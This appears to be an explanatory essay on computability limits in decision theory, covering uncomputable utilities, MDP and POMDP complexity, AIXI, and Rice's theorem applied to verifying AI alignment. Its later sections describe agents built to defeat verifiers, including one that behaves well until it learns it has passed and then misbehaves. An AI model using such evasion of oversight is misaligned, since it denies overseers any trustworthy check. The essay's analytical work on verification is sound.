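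We can easily generate a history with the right probabilities. We toss the coins, run the program one step per day and write down a 1 if it halts. We can also calculate the exact chance of a press on any given day, because a program can read at most n bits of itself in n steps, which leaves finitely many cases to check. But the chance that a press ever comes is the chance that a random program halts. This number, called Chaitin's constant or Ω, is uncomputable.

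A program of k bits contributes 1/2^k to Ω if it halts. If we could calculate Ω as accurately as we liked, we could solve the halting problem. We would run all programs side by side, add up the contributions of those that halt, and wait until the total was less than 1/2^k below Ω. Any program of k bits or fewer that was still running would then never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω.

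The expected utility of Kosoy's gamble is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. Waiting for more information doesn't help. We can calculate the chance s of a press in the first n days. After n days without a press, the chance of a later one is (Ω − s)/(1 − s), and anyone who could compute that could compute Ω. Kosoy therefore asks how often a utility function will be uncomputable while all the expectations an agent needs are computable. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework gives no general reason to expect this combination.

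Dropping countable additivity might avoid this problem. In this example, countable additivity requires the probability that a press ever comes to equal the infinite sum of the probabilities for the separate days. Demski pointed out, in reply to a different commenter, that the framework doesn't need this rule. An agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many of its beliefs. Without it, the agent in Kosoy's example could choose any computable number c above Ω as its probability of a press, and update it to (c − s)/(1 − s) after n days. All its expectations would then be computable, and no finite check would find an inconsistency.

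But they would be wrong. Suppose Ω were 0.6 and the agent chose 0.7. If no press ever came, its probability of a press would fall towards 0.25, and its expected utility would approach −5 instead of −10. So Kosoy's objection still holds for any agent that is supposed to get the probabilities right.

How much this matters depends on the decision. If the agent can press the button itself, it doesn't need to know Ω, because pressing gives it the maximum of 10. If it has to choose between Kosoy's gamble and a guaranteed outcome worth close to 20Ω − 10, it may be unable to work out which is better.

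### Whether anyone needs uncomputable utilities

Kosoy also doubted that we should care about uncomputable utility functions. Researchers don't yet understand agents with computable utility functions well, and Kosoy argued for studying that simpler case thoroughly before generalising for the sake of it.

If the utility function and the probability of each finite beginning of a history are computable, then so is expected utility. To compute it within a given margin of error, we find the horizon for that margin, multiply the probability of each beginning of that length by its approximate utility, and add the results. Kosoy's random program doesn't prevent this, because a press after the horizon hardly changes the utility.

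Continuity also guarantees that there is a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show what can go wrong without it. In their example, an agent that first acts on day t earns 1 − 1/t, and one that never acts earns nothing. Waiting one more day is always better, but waiting forever is worst of all, so no policy is best. Kosoy raised this possibility in the comments on Demski's essay and called discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated". (Demski's own button does have a best policy, which is to press it today. Continuity is enough to guarantee a best policy, but a discontinuous function may have one too.)

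Demski replied that the aim was to cover as many kinds of rational preference as possible, to avoid ruling out something people want. Since there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, Demski thought the standard had to be people's own judgment. If they look at what a system is doing and tell it to press the button now, it is misaligned and should learn from that feedback. Where there is no best policy, one could aim to limit how much the agent loses through its mistakes. Demski admitted having done nothing yet to test the hunch that this broader approach would lead to better guarantees.

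Another commenter gave the example of a computer that runs an arbitrary program and pays out if the program ever halts. The commenter thought it obviously sensible to want the payout, even though no program can compute in general whether it will come. Someone replied that the money isn't much use to a person who dies first. That is a good answer for payouts, but not for everything people care about. Someone who wants humanity never to die out may care as much about extinction in a billion years as in a thousand. This preference is discontinuous, but it seems neither strange nor irrational. Kosoy's technical objection is strong, but the claim that we can do without such preferences seems much weaker. A computable substitute may be good enough in practice, but it is a different preference, and choosing its discount rate is a value judgment.

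Even when utility is computable, expected utility can be undefined if an agent's beliefs are very broad. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment consistent with what it has seen. The environment returns a whole number, and the agent has a utility function on these numbers. Because a whole number has a finite description, a program can evaluate an outcome even if utility has no upper limit, as when each parcel delivered is worth one point. But de Blanc proved that if such a computable utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every action is undefined. The probabilities of the hypotheses can shrink only about as fast as some computable function, while the largest result among the first n hypotheses grows faster than any computable function,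 as busy beaver values do. The sum of probability times utility therefore does not converge.

With a continuous utility function, expected utility exists, but the agent may still be unable to compute it. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, weighs all hypotheses in a very general computable class, and no program can calculate the resulting probabilities exactly. Some of these hypotheses eventually stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter proved that if the agent assumes the worst wherever this happens, and a program can approximate its utility function from below, then a program can also approximate its expected utility from below. As with the button, nobody can tell in general how close the approximation is.

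### Working out a utility function from preferences

So far we have taken the utility function as given, but someone who wants to predict an agent usually has to start from its choices. Economists justify inferring a utility function from choices with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem sets three conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles with known chances. The agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings don't go in circles. If it likes gamble Q at least as much as P, it still does when the same coin toss might replace either of them with some third gamble. And no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, even if it calculates nothing and has no concept of utility.

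Suppose we give "parcel lost" a utility of 0 and "parcel on time" a utility of 1. If the agent thinks a late parcel is exactly as good as a 70% chance of "on time" and a 30% chance of "lost", then a late parcel has a utility of 0.7. The classical proof shows that such a number always exists but gives no method for finding it. This is a problem for the observer, who needs the utility function to calculate an expected utility.

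*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2025) gives a method that works under some extra conditions. A program must be able to list a set of simple outcomes that includes one as close as we like to any given outcome, and to compute the distances between these simple outcomes. The real numbers and this section's infinite histories both meet this condition. A simple gamble is a finite list of simple outcomes with fractions as probabilities. The agent's preferences must be continuous, meaning that if it strictly prefers one gamble to another, it still does after a small enough change to either. Finally, for each simple gamble, a program must be able to confirm that another gamble is strictly better or strictly worse whenever it is. The program may run forever if the two are equally good.

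Lopez-Wild proved that, under these conditions, the agent has a computable utility function. More generally, a program that can consult the agent's preferences can compute the function from them.

We can avoid getting stuck on ties by asking two questions at once. Suppose the true utility of a late parcel is exactly 0.5. If we ask only whether the agent prefers it to a 50% chance of "on time", neither answer is ever confirmed, so we wait forever. Instead, we can ask both whether a late parcel is better than a 1/3 chance of "on time" and whether it is worse than a 2/3 chance. At least one of these must be true, so we eventually get an answer, which rules out a third of the range. Repeating this on the remaining range, for twelve rounds in total, is enough to find the utility to within 0.01.

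Lopez-Wild also proved a partial converse. If the space of outcomes is compact in a computable sense, any agent that maximises the expectation of a computable utility function has preferences that meet the extra conditions. Whether this holds without compactness is an open question. The infinite histories discussed here form a compact space, for the same reason that one horizon is enough for all of them. So for gambles over these histories, an agent that meets the classical axioms has a computable utility function exactly when its preferences meet the extra conditions.

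These conditions exclude some agents to which the classical theorem applies, such as the button agent. It maximises expected utility, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but its preferences are not continuous. It strictly prefers a 50% chance of a press today, with no press otherwise, to never pressing. Changing "never" to "a press on day n" for a very large n counts as a tiny change, because the history stays the same until day n, yet it reverses the agent's preference. An observer can be sure that the agent has a utility function, but no program can evaluate that function on every history.

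Even when the theorem applies, the observer needs more than a record of past choices. The method may require the agent to compare any two simple gambles, and no finite number of comparisons can show that the agent's preferences are continuous. Any finite set of choices that fits the button agent also fits an agent whose reward for pressing starts to fall after some very distant day. The observer also can't always recognise a tie, since two expected utilities that agree to a thousand decimal places may still differ. Lopez-Wild leaves the search for efficient methods to later work.

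The theorem also covers only gambles with known chances, so it does not apply to bets on elections or share prices. For those, the observer has to work out the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* addresses part of this problem with an algorithm that computes numerical probabilities from an agent's judgments about which events are more likely. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether one can compute both probabilities and utilities from choices alone, as the observer would need to.

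## Computing which action is best

An agent that knows every relevant utility and probability may still be unable to work out which action is best. A driver planning a round trip through thirty towns already has too many routes to compare, and planning is harder still when actions have uncertain results and affect what the agent can do later. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Even if every verdict is easy to compute, whether a program can find the best policy depends on how much of the world the agent sees and how far ahead it has to look.

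### When the agent sees the whole state

A Markov decision process has a finite list of states and a finite list of actions. For each state and action, it specifies an expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. These don't depend on earlier states or actions. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, makes each day's reward count g times as much as the previous day's.

Suppose a delivery firm has one van, which is either sound or worn, and earns one point for each parcel that arrives on time. Each morning the driver decides whether to deliver or spend the day on repairs.

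| Van today | Action | Expected points today | Van tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Deliver | 1 | Sound 90%, worn 10% |
| Sound | Repair | 0 | Sound |
| Worn | Deliver | 0.5 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | 0 | Sound |

Policy iteration, a method that Ronald Howard published in 1960, starts with any policy and keeps improving it. With g = 0.9, suppose the driver begins by always delivering. A worn van is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 points. The value V of a sound van satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 5), so V is about 7.63. Repairing a worn van gives the driver a sound one tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 7.63 = 6.87 today. This is more than 5, so the driver switches to repairing the van whenever it is worn. Under the new policy, a sound van is worth 9.17 and a worn one 8.26, and no change of action in either state improves on this. In a Markov decision process, this proves that no other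 policy does better.

With 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10^30 policies, but a program doesn't have to try them all. It can treat the values as unknowns in a linear program, a problem in which one minimises a sum subject to inequalities without squares or products of unknowns. The value of each state must be at least as large as what each action there would yield:

V(state) ≥ reward + g × (average V of the next state)

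The smallest numbers that satisfy all these inequalities are the values under the best policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that programs can solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They also showed that splitting the work among many processors probably can't make it dramatically faster, unless each action has only one possible result.

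The older algorithms may need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in a linear program have more digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Policy iteration avoids this if the discount factor g is fixed, but its guarantee gets worse as g approaches 1. Ye (2023), in *Open Questions on the Markov Decision/Game Process*, gives a bound of about n/(1 − g) × log(m/(1 − g)) rounds for m states and n actions in total, and asks whether some algorithm could avoid this dependence on g. OpenAI answered the question on 24 November 2026 by releasing an algorithm that solves any linear program in a number of arithmetic operations that does not depend on the size of the numbers. The guaranteed number of operations therefore no longer has to be larger for a very patient agent, whose g is close to 1, than for an impatient one. Kalai (2026), in *The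 Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists the algorithm among several AI results on linear programming.

The driver may also know only roughly how often vans wear out. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know each probability only to within some margin and plan for the worst case. It proves that a version of policy iteration is still efficient for a fixed discount factor.

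All these guarantees are relative to the length of a full list of the states, which can be much longer than the description of the problem. A depot with 100 vans that share one repair bay takes a few lines to describe, but it has 2^100 states. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, proved that for some very compact ways of describing a process, no program can always find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about what computers can do quickly.

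### When the agent sees only part of the state

Suppose the driver can't tell whether the van is worn and learns only whether each parcel arrived on time. A sound van always delivers on time, and a worn one does so half the time. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that depend on a hidden state.

The driver's best action now depends on the probability that the van is worn. If the van starts out sound, this probability is 10% after one punctual delivery, 14.7% after two and 17.2% after three. With more punctual deliveries it keeps rising towards 20% without reaching it, but a late parcel raises it to 100%. So even with only two hidden states, a policy may need to distinguish infinitely many situations.

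A limit on the number of steps makes the number of situations finite, but finding the best action can still be very hard. Suppose an agent has to set 50 switches, one after another. Before it starts, an inspector secretly picks one of 200 rules. Each rule lists positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its listed position. The agent earns a point if its settings satisfy the inspector's rule.

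If the agent knows the rule, it can set one of the three switches correctly and ignore the rest. If it doesn't, it must satisfy all 200 rules at once to be certain of the point. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Yet the process needs only about 20,000 states to keep track of the chosen rule, the next switch and whether the rule is satisfied yet.

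Now suppose the agent and a coin take turns setting the switches, and the agent sees each toss before making its next choice. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee that all the rules end up satisfied, however the coin lands, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy in a POMDP is also PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states. A program can find the best policy with little memory by exploring one possible sequence of actions and observations at a time, but there may be exponentially many sequences.

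A polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem would also give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but it is still an open question whether P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, equals NP. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) notes that none of the AI solutions to 372 major open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026 brought this question closer to an answer.

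### When there is no limit on the number of steps

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that the problem becomes undecidable if a POMDP can go on forever. No program can determine, for every such POMDP and every target, whether some policy has an expected total reward above the target. They proved this with and without discounting, along with similar results for the average reward per step and for avoiding a bad state.

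Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. After each letter, it moves to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and its current state. It accepts the word if it finishes in one of certain states. No program can decide, for every automaton and threshold, whether the automaton accepts some word with probability above the threshold. The problem is undecidable even for one particular automaton with seven states and five letters, if its starting probabilities can vary.

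Choosing actions for an agent that observes nothing is the same problem as choosing a word for an automaton. The actions are the letters, and the hidden state of the world is the state of the automaton. Since the agent has nothing to react to, its policy is a fixed list of actions. A program that could decide whether some policy beats a target could therefore also answer the question about automata.

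A question about such a small machine can be undecidable because a probability can have any number of digits, which lets a few hidden states store a text of any length. We can use this to turn a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946 into a POMDP.

1. In Post's puzzle, each kind of tile has one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and there are unlimited copies of each. The question is whether some row of tiles reads the same along the top as along the bottom. Let the words consist of the digits 1 and 2. With the tiles 1/12 and 22/2, laying the first to the left of the second solves the puzzle, because both lines read 122. No program can decide whether every set of tiles has a solution.

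2. The agent builds a row from right to left, and a hidden coin stores the top line. The coin starts with its blue side up. When the agent lays a tile with 22 on top, the coin becomes red with probability 0.22 if it was blue, and stays red with probability 0.23 if it was red. If the chance of red was p before, it is now 0.22 + p/100, so the digits 22 have moved in front of the digits of p. A tile with 1 on top changes p to 0.1 + p/10. After both tiles, the chance of red is 0.122. Another coin stores the bottom line in the same way.

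3. The agent can declare the row finished at any time. Let x and y be the chances of red for the top and bottom lines. To compare them, the process keeps two independent copies of each coin and makes two pairs, each with one top coin and one bottom coin. A pair scores 1 if only its top coin is red, −1 if only its bottom coin is red, and 0 otherwise. Its average score is x − y. The agent pays a fine equal to the product of the two scores (a negative fine is a gain), so the expected fine is (x − y)². This is zero if the lines match and positive if they don't.

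4. Finishing a correct row also earns a small bonus. If no word on a tile is longer than two digits, two different lines on a row of n tiles make x and y differ by at least 1/100^n, so the expected fine is at least 1/10,000^n. The process therefore includes a hidden ticket that survives each tile with probability 1/10,000 and pays half a point at the end. The expected bonus is half of 1/10,000^n, which is too small to cover the fine for a wrong row. Declaring an empty row finished earns nothing.

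The agent can therefore achieve an expected reward above 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The process needs fewer than forty hidden states, and computing its rewards takes only simple arithmetic. Discounting doesn't change the answer, because it multiplies the expected reward by a power of g, which is positive.

### What discounting makes possible

Even the best possible row in this puzzle earns an average of at most 0.00005 points, so an agent that never finishes a row is within 0.01 of the best policy. The agent can therefore act almost optimally without knowing whether the puzzle has a solution.

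More generally, suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. If an agent plans for H steps and ignores everything after them, the rewards it ignores are worth at most

g^H R + g^(H+1) R + g^(H+2) R + ... = g^H R/(1 − g)

There are only finitely many ways to act over H steps, so a program can compare them all. The best of them falls short of the best policy by at most this amount. (If rewards can be as low as −R, the shortfall can be twice as large.) With R = 1 and g = 0.9, keeping the shortfall to at most 0.01 takes 66 steps, the same horizon as for computing the value of a single history. With g = 0.99 it takes 917 steps, and with g = 0.999 it takes 11,508.

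With discounting, the exact question of whether some policy beats the target remains undecidable, though it is semi-decidable. A program can make its error as small as we like by looking further ahead, so if some policy beats the target, the program will eventually confirm it. But if the best possible value exactly equals the target, the program will run forever, because a policy might still beat the target by less than any margin checked so far.

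Without discounting, even a rough answer may be impossible to compute. Suppose an agent wants to reach a goal and doesn't mind how long it takes. In some POMDPs it can succeed with a probability above 99%, and in others every policy has less than a 1% chance. No program can reliably tell these two kinds apart, even if every case it receives is guaranteed to be one or the other. Madani and colleagues showed that approximation problems like this one are also undecidable.

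Discounting makes a near-optimal policy computable, but finding one can still take too long. With two actions and two observations, there are 4^66, or about 5 × 10^39, possible histories of 66 steps. A clever algorithm may be able to ignore most of them in a particular problem, but *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms probably can't guarantee a policy whose value is within a constant amount, or a constant factor, of the best.

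### An agent that considers every computable world

The agents above know the probabilities of their process, but AIXI, the idealised agent, doesn't know which world it is in. Its hypotheses include all computable environments. It updates their weights as it observes the results of its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It can easily compute how good a result is, because each observation comes with the reward it has just received, a number between 0 and 1.

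In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used the arithmetical hierarchy to work out how far AIXI is from being computable. The hierarchy ranks problems by how much help a program would need to solve them. Level 1 contains the computable problems. Level 2 contains the limit-computable problems, for which a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell in general when it has. Level 3 contains the problems that such a program could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. Level 4 requires a stronger oracle, which also answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle.

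| Agent | Exactly best policy | Policy within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI, counting all expected rewards | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, original definition | Level 4 | Level 3 |

The table gives upper limits for agents with discounted rewards and no last step. Allowing a small margin lowers the level by one in every row because the agent no longer has to recognise ties. The agent can take either of two equally good actions, but checking that they are exactly equal can be harder than computing either value. An agent that knows its environment can also stop at a finite horizon, so its near-optimal policy is computable.

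The original definition is harder to compute because it counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, while some of AIXI's hypotheses describe worlds that may end. It also leads to odd choices, as in a world Leike and Hutter describe where one action earns a full point and then ends the world, and the other earns a tiny reward and lets the world continue without any more rewards. An agent that follows the original definition takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts the full point and makes a near-optimal policy limit-computable.

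They also proved that no program can follow AIXI's exact policy. If one could, there would be a computable world that runs the same program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI gives this world some positive weight w from the start. As AIXI follows its policy and gets no reward, the expected value of continuing falls towards 0. But this world has predicted every observation correctly, so its weight hasn't fallen, and deviating is still worth at least w. Eventually deviating would have a higher expected value than following the policy, which contradicts the policy being optimal.

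Leike and Hutter think that a theory of ideal agents can guide practical research only if the ideal is limit-computable. Near-optimal AIXI meets that standard, but the standard is low because a program that approximates near-optimal AIXI can recommend an action at any time without being able to tell how bad the recommendation might be. For some choices of the programming language that AIXI uses to weigh hypotheses, no program can compute even a near-optimal policy outright. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives similar computability results for agents that seek information instead of reward, so the difficulty comes from the enormous class of possible worlds rather than the particular goal. An agent that considered only a finite list of known, computable worlds could compute a near-optimal policy for the same rewards.

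### How much computation a moral theory requires

Moral theories can also serve as value specifications, and a few researchers have tried to measure how much computation they require. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, stated a condition for an acceptable action under each of three theories and analysed how long the condition takes to check. Hedonism was the easiest to check. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions, both took exponential time in the worst case.

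Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) found that checking a whole plan against a deontological rule takes time proportional to the plan's length, but judging it by utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examined a wider range of problems, including some from virtue ethics, and found that most were too hard to solve efficiently in general.

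The results on plans compare two different tasks, so they don't show that following duties is computationally easier than pursuing good consequences. The deontologist starts with a finished plan and a list of forbidden acts, and only has to check whether the plan contains any of them. The utilitarian has to establish that no other available plan leads to a better outcome. If the utilitarian also starts with a finished plan and only has to say how good its outcome is, that is quick too, as it was for a single round trip. If both have to find a plan, the deontologist may need to search for a way to get medicine to a patient without ever doing anything forbidden, which is also PSPACE-complete when the description of the world is compact.

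The wording of a duty also affects how hard it is to check. A program can check "never press the red button" by reading through the plan, but for "never do anything that leads to a death" it has to predict what the plan will cause. Consequentialism is also easier to apply if any outcome above a certain standard is acceptable, because checking a plan then doesn't require comparing it with every alternative. Finding an acceptable plan may still be hard.

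These models also assume that someone has already supplied the utilities, the list of forbidden acts and a description of what each action does. In many real moral problems, supplying these takes most of the effort. A worst-case result doesn't mean that typical decisions are hard, since someone choosing between two hospitals for an injured passenger has only two options to compare.

Many utilitarians would add that their theory is about what makes an act right, and doesn't require people to find the right act by calculation. On this view, utilitarianism could be true even if nobody could work out the best action. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to build a utilitarian machine. The machine has to use a procedure that finishes in time, and its designers need a separate argument that the actions it picks are good enough.

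## Checking whether an arbitrary agent conforms

An argument that a machine's actions are good enough must show that the machine conforms in every situation it can meet. To automate such arguments for software from many suppliers, a company would need a verifier that can take any program and always determine correctly whether it obeys a given rule. In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that for almost every rule about what programs compute, no such verifier exists.

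### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it outputs for them. "Returns a shortest round trip for every map" is semantic, but "has fewer than a thousand lines" isn't, because we can add useless lines to a program without changing its results. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

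The usual proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives in a few lines, shows that a verifier for such a property would solve the halting problem. Suppose a verifier could decide whether any given program is a correct route planner. Let Planner be a slow but correct one that tries every route. For any program T and input I, we can write this program:

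```
M(map):
    run T on I and ignore the result
    return Planner(map)
```

If T halts on I, M returns the same routes as Planner, only later, so M is a correct route planner. If T runs forever on I, M never reaches its second line, so it never returns a route. By giving M's text to the verifier, we could therefore find out whether T halts on I without running M. Since no program can do this for every T and I, the verifier can't exist.

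The proof does not depend on routes. It needs one program that has the property, and the property must be one that a program running forever on every input lacks. Such a program does have some properties, such as "never returns a route longer than 100 km", because it never returns anything. For these properties, we replace Planner with a program that lacks the property, and M then lacks it exactly when T halts.

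### A program that halts and then does harm

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to the safety of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. They assumed the best case, in which someone has already defined harm exactly, and asked whether a function Harm(R, D) could determine for every program R and input D whether running R on D harms humans. Their proof uses a program with two steps:

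```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The proof assumes that running T can't hurt anyone by itself, because it is a calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

This is Rice's proof with harm in place of routes, plus a step from programs in general to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, that its input can include any program, and that its programming language has an operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment, which means stopping the superintelligence if it would do harm and letting it run otherwise, cannot be computed.

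The assumptions are too weak for this conclusion. A computer that runs any program a user types in and shows the result on a screen, but has no connection to the safe, can simulate every program and never opens the safe. The proof works only if the harmful act depends on the result of an arbitrary computation. The assumptions imply that someone could write an agent like that, but not that every superintelligence is one.

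Their standard for containment is also very high. A guard that stopped every machine would prevent all harm but fail their test, because harmless machines must be allowed to run. For the same reason, they are too pessimistic when they write that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate. A verifier that rejects every program it can't prove harmless never approves a harmful one, so its only errors are rejections of harmless programs.

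### An agent that runs its own verifier

Rice's proof shows that every verifier makes a mistake somewhere but doesn't identify the mistake. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that a given verifier will misjudge. They assume a judge program that decides whether a single output is acceptable for a given input, and a verifier meant to decide whether all of an agent's outputs are acceptable. The agent contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the agent's own code. The agent then produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it, and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it.

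A program can use its own full text without storing a complete copy, because it can rebuild the text from a shorter part. An English example is the instruction: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can be rewritten to use its own text in this way.

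Changing the verifier to handle this agent correctly doesn't help, because the new verifier has a different text, and there is a corresponding agent for that text too. Keeping the verifier secret would make it harder to write such an agent on purpose, but the agent would still be a possible program, so the verifier would still not be correct for all programs.

Melo and colleagues consider a verifier that always answers, while Pérez-Acle uses a similar agent against sound verifiers that may run forever. The agent searches for evidence that would make the verifier approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound verifier can never approve this agent, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The agent is therefore safe, but the verifier can't confirm it. Pérez-Acle built such agents for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each agent was only about 940 characters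 longer than its verifier.

### Robots that never stop

A program M that runs T to the end before doing anything else would not work well as a robot, because a robot has to keep responding to its surroundings. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) therefore study machines that repeat a cycle endlessly. In each cycle, the robot reads its sensors, executes at most a fixed number of instructions, and acts or stays idle. Its behaviour is the set of all endless sequences of sensor readings and actions that it can produce, and it satisfies a property if all of those sequences do.

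We can prove a version of Rice's theorem for these robots by having them run T a few instructions per cycle. Take the rule "never drive through a red light", which an idle robot obeys. We build a robot that stays idle while it runs T in the background and starts driving through red lights if T halts. For a rule that an idle robot breaks, such as "answer every customer", we build a robot that obeys the rule while it runs T and goes idle forever if T halts. Each robot breaks its rule exactly when T halts.

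The theorem requires the rule to meet a condition that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regularity. A sequence that breaks the rule must still break it if we add a period of idling at the front, and if idling forever breaks the rule, idling forever after some activity must break it too. Without this condition, the theorem would be false. For example, "Stay still for the first minute" isn't regular, since a robot that moves too early would obey the rule if it had idled for a minute first. But a program can check this rule by trying every possible one-minute sequence of sensor signals, because there are only finitely many.

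*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that none of this needs a new theorem, because one can treat the history of an agent's interaction with its environment as the output of an ordinary program and apply Rice's theorem directly. That works if there is no limit on how long the agents can take to respond. It doesn't work for a class in which every robot responds within a fixed number of instructions, because Rice's proof relies on programs outside that class. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen are therefore right that their robots need a separate proof.

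A verifier might read the robot's program, test the robot in situations of its choice, and announce a verdict after a finite time. A robot can defeat any such verifier, even one that isn't a program, by behaving well until it learns that it has passed and then misbehaving. Keeping the verdict secret from the robot would prevent this, but a verifier that is itself a program would still fail because of the version of Rice's theorem for robots.

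### Rules about how a machine works

People may also care about how a machine gets its results. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem doesn't cover this, because it applies only to semantic traits, which depend only on what a program computes. Speed is not semantic, because we can always slow a program down without changing its answers. Fox argues that morality depends partly on speed. If a self-driving bus has one second to avoid a cliff, a program that finds the right answer after an hour is no use. Secrecy can also depend on inner workings, since a machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, and that the theorem doesn't establish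 this for morality or containment either.

This correction is fair but makes little difference for morality and containment. Fox proves that some non-semantic traits are undecidable, and we can often prove a particular trait undecidable without Rice's theorem. For secrecy, suppose a program runs another program T on input I, using a notation that can't spell out the secret, and then writes the secret in its memory. It leaks the secret exactly when T halts on I, so whether an arbitrary program leaks the secret is undecidable.

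A requirement to be fast doesn't help either. Consider an agent that receives a message of n letters, runs T on I for n steps, and does something terrible if T has halted by then. Otherwise, it sends a harmless reply. This agent always responds promptly, and it behaves well on every message exactly when T never halts. So even if we know that every agent is fast, we can't always decide whether it is moral, as long as there is no limit on the length of the messages. (Intelligence is less clear, because we would first need an exact definition.)

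### Confirming violations and confirming conformity

A program can detect every agent that violates the rule "never open the safe", just as it can confirm every case of halting. It runs the agent for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on, until the safe opens. But even if the safe stays closed for a trillion steps, the agent could open it on the next one. No method can confirm every agent that obeys the rule, because it could also be used to confirm every case in which a program never halts, which is impossible.

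For many other rules, no program can even find all the violations. Pérez-Acle proved this for the rules about the two secret memos and about answering every request.

| Rule | Can a program confirm every violation? | Can a program confirm every case of conformity? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for both memos | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
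| Write a log entry before doing anything else | No | Yes |

Suppose an agent publishes "all well" immediately if it received the first memo. If it received the second, it runs program T on input I and then publishes "all well". If T never halts, the second report stays empty forever, which reveals which memo the agent has. But an observer can't tell an agent that will never publish from one that is slow, so nobody can confirm every leak of this kind. Conformity is no easier to confirm, because an agent that runs T on I and then publishes its memo keeps the secret exactly when T never halts.

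For the rule about requests, an agent that has answered a million customers may ignore the next one, and it may still answer a request it hasn't answered yet.

The log rule is different because a finite record can prove that an agent conforms. Once the agent has written the entry, nothing it does later can undo its conformity. Pérez-Acle proved that, for any rule about visible behaviour, a program can confirm every conforming agent only if each one eventually does something that establishes conformity for good, and a program can list the records that count. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can. This is good advice for audits and permissions, but most of what people want from an agent can't be expressed as a required act. The log rule, for example, still allows an agent to empty the safe after writing the entry.

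### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

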